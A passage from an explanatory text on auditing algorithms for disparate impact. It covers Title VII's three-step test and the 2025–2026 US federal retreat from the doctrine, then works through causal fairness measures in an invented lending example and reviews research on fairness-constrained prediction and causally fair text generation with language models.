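A low ratio only starts a case under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government on the law, describes three steps. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

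The first step involves a causal claim. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, the Supreme Court called for a "robust causality requirement", so that defendants would not have to answer for racial disparities they did not create. This may sound like a demand for TE, but the two concern different interventions. TE changes people's race or sex and leaves the bank's practice alone. The legal question is what happens to the gap when the practice changes and the people stay the same. If m is the current practice and m′ is the alternative, the answer is

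TV(m) − TV(m′)

which is a difference between two TVs. An auditor who can run the model can calculate it by putting the same applications through both versions. This doesn't require a causal diagram for sex or race, although it does assume that the change of practice would not affect who applies.

The part of a gap that a rule accounts for can be very different from TE. The bank described earlier approves fewer applicants from one district, whatever their race. The TE of applicants' own race was 0, but TV was −24 points. The gap would disappear if the bank applied the same approval rate in every district, so its rule accounts for all 24 points. A TE of zero would therefore be a weak defence at the first step.

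The rule and segregated housing were both necessary for the gap, and no formula can divide the 24 points between them. A lawyer for the bank could still argue that segregation created the gap. On the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, a plaintiff must show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not external factors or the employer's other practices. The result also depends on m′. A plaintiff who compares the rule with a uniform rate will find a larger effect than one who compares it with a milder version of the same rule.

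### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, rejected the doctrine insofar as it creates what the order called a near-insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for federally funded programmes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau followed on April 22, 2026, with a rule on credit that took effect on July 21. According to the bureau's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, it deleted the "effects test" and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability.

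In an opinion on employment issued on June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for disparate effects regardless of likely intent, and so push employers towards decisions based on race. Its main example is *Ricci*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven discriminated by throwing out exam results for fear of being sued over them. The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. According to the Justice Department's summary, an employer need only show that a test is reasonable, useful or helpful for a valid business purpose.

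Other agencies have since taken similar steps. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. In July the Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its part of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, and other agencies' use of the guidelines would not change.

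None of this repealed Title VII. The opinion does not end private lawsuits or state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), and it lacks the legal weight of a court ruling, as CBS News noted. Lenders still face strict rules in California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) argues that the disparate-impact provisions remain one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for AI screening. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, has an interest in defending the agency's earlier work, but the statute supports her central point, because Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991.

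An auditor in the United States therefore still has reason to calculate TV, though a federal agency is now less likely to ask for it. The opinion also makes the other measures more useful. A plaintiff who has to rule out innocent explanations will want to know how large a gap remains between similar applicants, and whether another model would have worked as well.

### Choosing a measure

An auditor should decide which question to answer before choosing a measure. The table uses the earlier notation, with E1 for the total effect among members of a1.

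| Question | Measure | Data and assumptions | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the groups that applied get different results? | TV, or the ratio of rates | Attribute and prediction only | Why the results differ, or how people who did not apply would fare |
| How would the overall rate differ if everyone belonged to a1 instead of a0? | TE | Every confounder on record and correctly classified, with both groups at every level | Which route the effect takes, how it falls on each group, and any gap due to confounders |
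| How much do the members of a1 lose by belonging to it? | E1 | As for TE, but a0 needs members only at levels where a1 has some | Which route the effect takes, or what a0 would lose |
| Does the model treat the same application differently? | Direct effect | Access to the model, or records of all confounders and mediators | Any effect of the attribute on what the application contains |
| How much of the gap would another practice remove? | TV(m) − TV(m′) | The same applications run through both versions | Whether the attribute shaped the applications, or whether the change would alter who applies |

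The measure in the last row is the closest to the legal question. To address the third step of a Title VII case, the auditor also needs a record of how well the selected people later performed.

### One lending audit, three remedies

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications, and its model starts with a 30% chance of approval. It adds 10 points for older applicants and 40 for those with high incomes, and takes off 5 if the title on the form is "Ms". (The case is invented, so the figures are exact.) Among younger applicants, 50% of men and 40% of women have high incomes. Among older ones, 80% of men and 60% of women do. The approvals are as follows:

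| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 123 of 300 (41%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Older | 59 of 100 (59%) | 216 of 300 (72%) |
| All | 182 of 400 (45.5%) | 366 of 600 (61%) |

TV is −15.5 points and the ratio is 0.75. This example assumes that sex influences income but not age, that men and women differ in age because the bank's advertising mainly reaches young women, and that nothing relevant is missing. The gap is 9 points among younger applicants and 13 among older ones, so TE is −10.6 and E1 is −10. Of the 10 points in E1, 5 come from the title and 5 come through income. The remaining 5.5 points of TV are the baseline difference, which comes from age.

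Each part suggests a different remedy. The bank could delete the title from the model's inputs. It could halve the weight on income and raise everyone's starting chance so that it makes the same number of loans. Or it could advertise to older women until 200 more of them apply.

| Remedy | TV | Ratio | TE | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −15.5 | 0.75 | −10.6 | −5 |
| Delete the title | −10.5 | 0.83 | −5.6 | 0 |
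| Halve the weight on income | −11.5 | 0.81 | −7.8 | −5 |
| Attract 200 more older women | −11.0 | 0.82 | −11.0 | −5 |

All three bring the ratio above four-fifths, so an auditor who reported only the ratio would rate them about equally. (The guideline covers jobs, not loans, but the arithmetic is the same.) But the advertising campaign doesn't remedy how the model treats women, and it does nothing for those who had already applied. It makes TE slightly worse, because sex matters more among older applicants and there are now more of them. The campaign may still be worthwhile, since 118 of the 200 new applicants would get loans.

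The title is the easiest input to decide on, because it can hardly have a business purpose. Deleting the field works in this model, but if the bank retrains the model without it, the new version may put more weight on other inputs that differ between women and men. A test that swaps titles would not detect that shift, so the auditor should compare the approval rates of women and men with the same age and income before and after retraining.

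Whether to change the weight on income depends on how well income predicts repayment, which an auditor cannot learn from the approvals. Halving the weight reduces TV by 4 points. Of these, 2.5 come from the effect of sex on income, and the other 1.5 are spurious, because older applicants have higher incomes and more of the men are older. Changing the weight on one input can affect several parts of the gap, so an auditor should rerun the model to find the new gap instead of subtracting one part from the total.

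### When the measure becomes a training target

In the lending audit, people chose the remedy after seeing the parts. Developers can instead train a model to make TV zero and let the algorithm determine how. Plečko and Bareinboim's *Fair Prediction Theorem*, the result mentioned earlier about offsetting effects in linear models, concerns the most accurate linear predictor with a TV of zero.

A small example shows why the direct, indirect and spurious effects of such a predictor almost never all vanish. It comes from Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, who use it for a related purpose. Half the people have A = 1, there are no confounders, and

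W = βA + ε_W

Y = αA + γW + ε_Y

where the two ε terms are independent noise. Let the predictor be Ŷ = aA + gW. Its direct effect is a, its indirect effect is gβ, and its TV is a + gβ. Training for a TV of zero forces a = −gβ, so the predictor becomes

Ŷ = g(W − βA) = gε_W

The squared error is smallest when g = γ. The direct effect is then −γβ and the indirect effect is +γβ. Both are zero only if γ or β is exactly zero, which almost never happens in a random draw. With no confounders, training for a TE of zero would produce the same predictor.

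A numerical example also shows what training gains by offsetting one effect with another. Let A = 1 stand for women, with α = −1, β = −1, γ = 2 and a variance of 1 for ε_W. The last column gives the squared error that each constraint adds.

| Constraint | Direct effect | Indirect effect | TV | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| No direct effect | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0.5 |
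| TV of zero | +2 | −2 | 0 | 4.5 |
| No direct or indirect effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.5 |

The paper's formula for the last row contains αγβ where the algebra gives 2αγβ, and the table uses the corrected version. The predictor in the last row has to ignore W, which adds 4 to the error, while the one in the third row can still use W to tell one woman from another. To keep W, the training gives every woman a bonus of 2. A company that trained its model this way to avoid a disparate-impact claim would have built in a rule that treats women and men differently, which is the kind of response the Office of Legal Counsel objects to.

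Plečko and Bareinboim use such comparisons to measure how much removing each path increases the error. In the table, removing the direct effect first narrows the gap by 1 and adds 0.5 to the error, which is 2 units of gap per unit of error. Removing the indirect effect next narrows the gap by 2 and adds 8 to the error, which is 0.25 units of gap per unit of error. These increases depend on the order. Removing the indirect effect first adds 6, and removing the direct effect next adds 2.5. The paper averages over the orders, a method that game theorists call the *Shapley value*. For the table, the average increase would be 1.5 for the direct effect and 7 for the indirect effect.

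Plečko and Bareinboim tested the method on several real datasets and concluded that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict. Other researchers have found negligible conflict, but Plečko and Bareinboim point out that those studies often require equal error rates. A perfect predictor meets that requirement, but it cannot have a TV of zero if the outcomes themselves differ between the groups. Measuring how much accuracy is lost by removing each path could be useful in court. A plaintiff who proposes a model without some path has to show that it works equally well, and the paper notes that some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted a sufficient loss of accuracy as a justification for keeping a practice.

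In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) make a broader case against causal constraints. They imagine a college that can admit a fixed share of its applicants and wants both more graduates and more diversity. One kind of constraint limits how decisions affect disparities between groups, and the other limits how race affects decisions. The second kind implies a TE of zero when it is averaged over everyone and applied to all causal paths. They prove that a policy under either kind of constraint is almost always worse than some other policy on both of the college's aims.

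Even more oddly, counterfactual fairness, the standard proposed by Kusner and colleagues, can require a college to admit all applicants with equal probability, whatever their qualifications. Suppose the college sees only race and a test score, and an applicant with a given score could have had any of many scores as a member of the other group. The standard requires the applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance over those other scores. For the applicants with the highest chance, this is possible only if all those other scores carry the same chance. Repeating the argument from those scores eventually covers everyone. The argument fails if each person's score exactly determines the score they would have had in the other group, but few people would defend that assumption about a real test.

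The proofs are sound, but they cover only a policy's results. Someone who objects to judging applicants by race at all won't be persuaded because a policy produces more graduates and more diversity. The policies that do best on those aims generally set different standards by race, which the Supreme Court ruled against in 2023, so a US college could not lawfully adopt them. The critique is more convincing as a warning against constraining everything at once. An auditor can measure the total effect, or an effect within a subgroup, without asking the developer to make it zero.

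*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, October 2026) describes a method that lets the user choose which causal paths to remove. In its example, an analyst needs invented applicant profiles to test an employment service. The analyst supplies sex and age, and the language model fills in education, employment and salary. The analyst wants no direct effect of sex on employment or salary, but would accept differences that arise through education. A filter that made TV zero would remove those differences too.

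The method first picks out the variables in the request and estimates from census data how they are related in the population. A language model proposes a causal diagram, and the user selects the effects to remove. The program then alters the population model to remove them, draws a profile from the altered model, and has the language model put it into words. The order of these steps matters when a request works backwards from an outcome, for example by giving an applicant's salary and asking for their sex. The program removes the effects before it looks up which sex goes with that salary.

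Users cannot always keep one path and drop the rest, because the data may not determine the effect of that path. In the example, sex influences education and education influences employment, so someone who wants to keep the differences that arise through employment should also keep those that arise through education.

Okanović and colleagues tested the method with four language models on three real settings and one synthetic dataset. They prove that it works when the user removes all the discriminatory effects and the causal diagram is right. The guarantee applies to the altered population model, and therefore to the education, job and salary in each profile. It doesn't apply to the wording of the profiles, so a language model can still describe a man as decisive and a woman with the same job and salary as empathetic.
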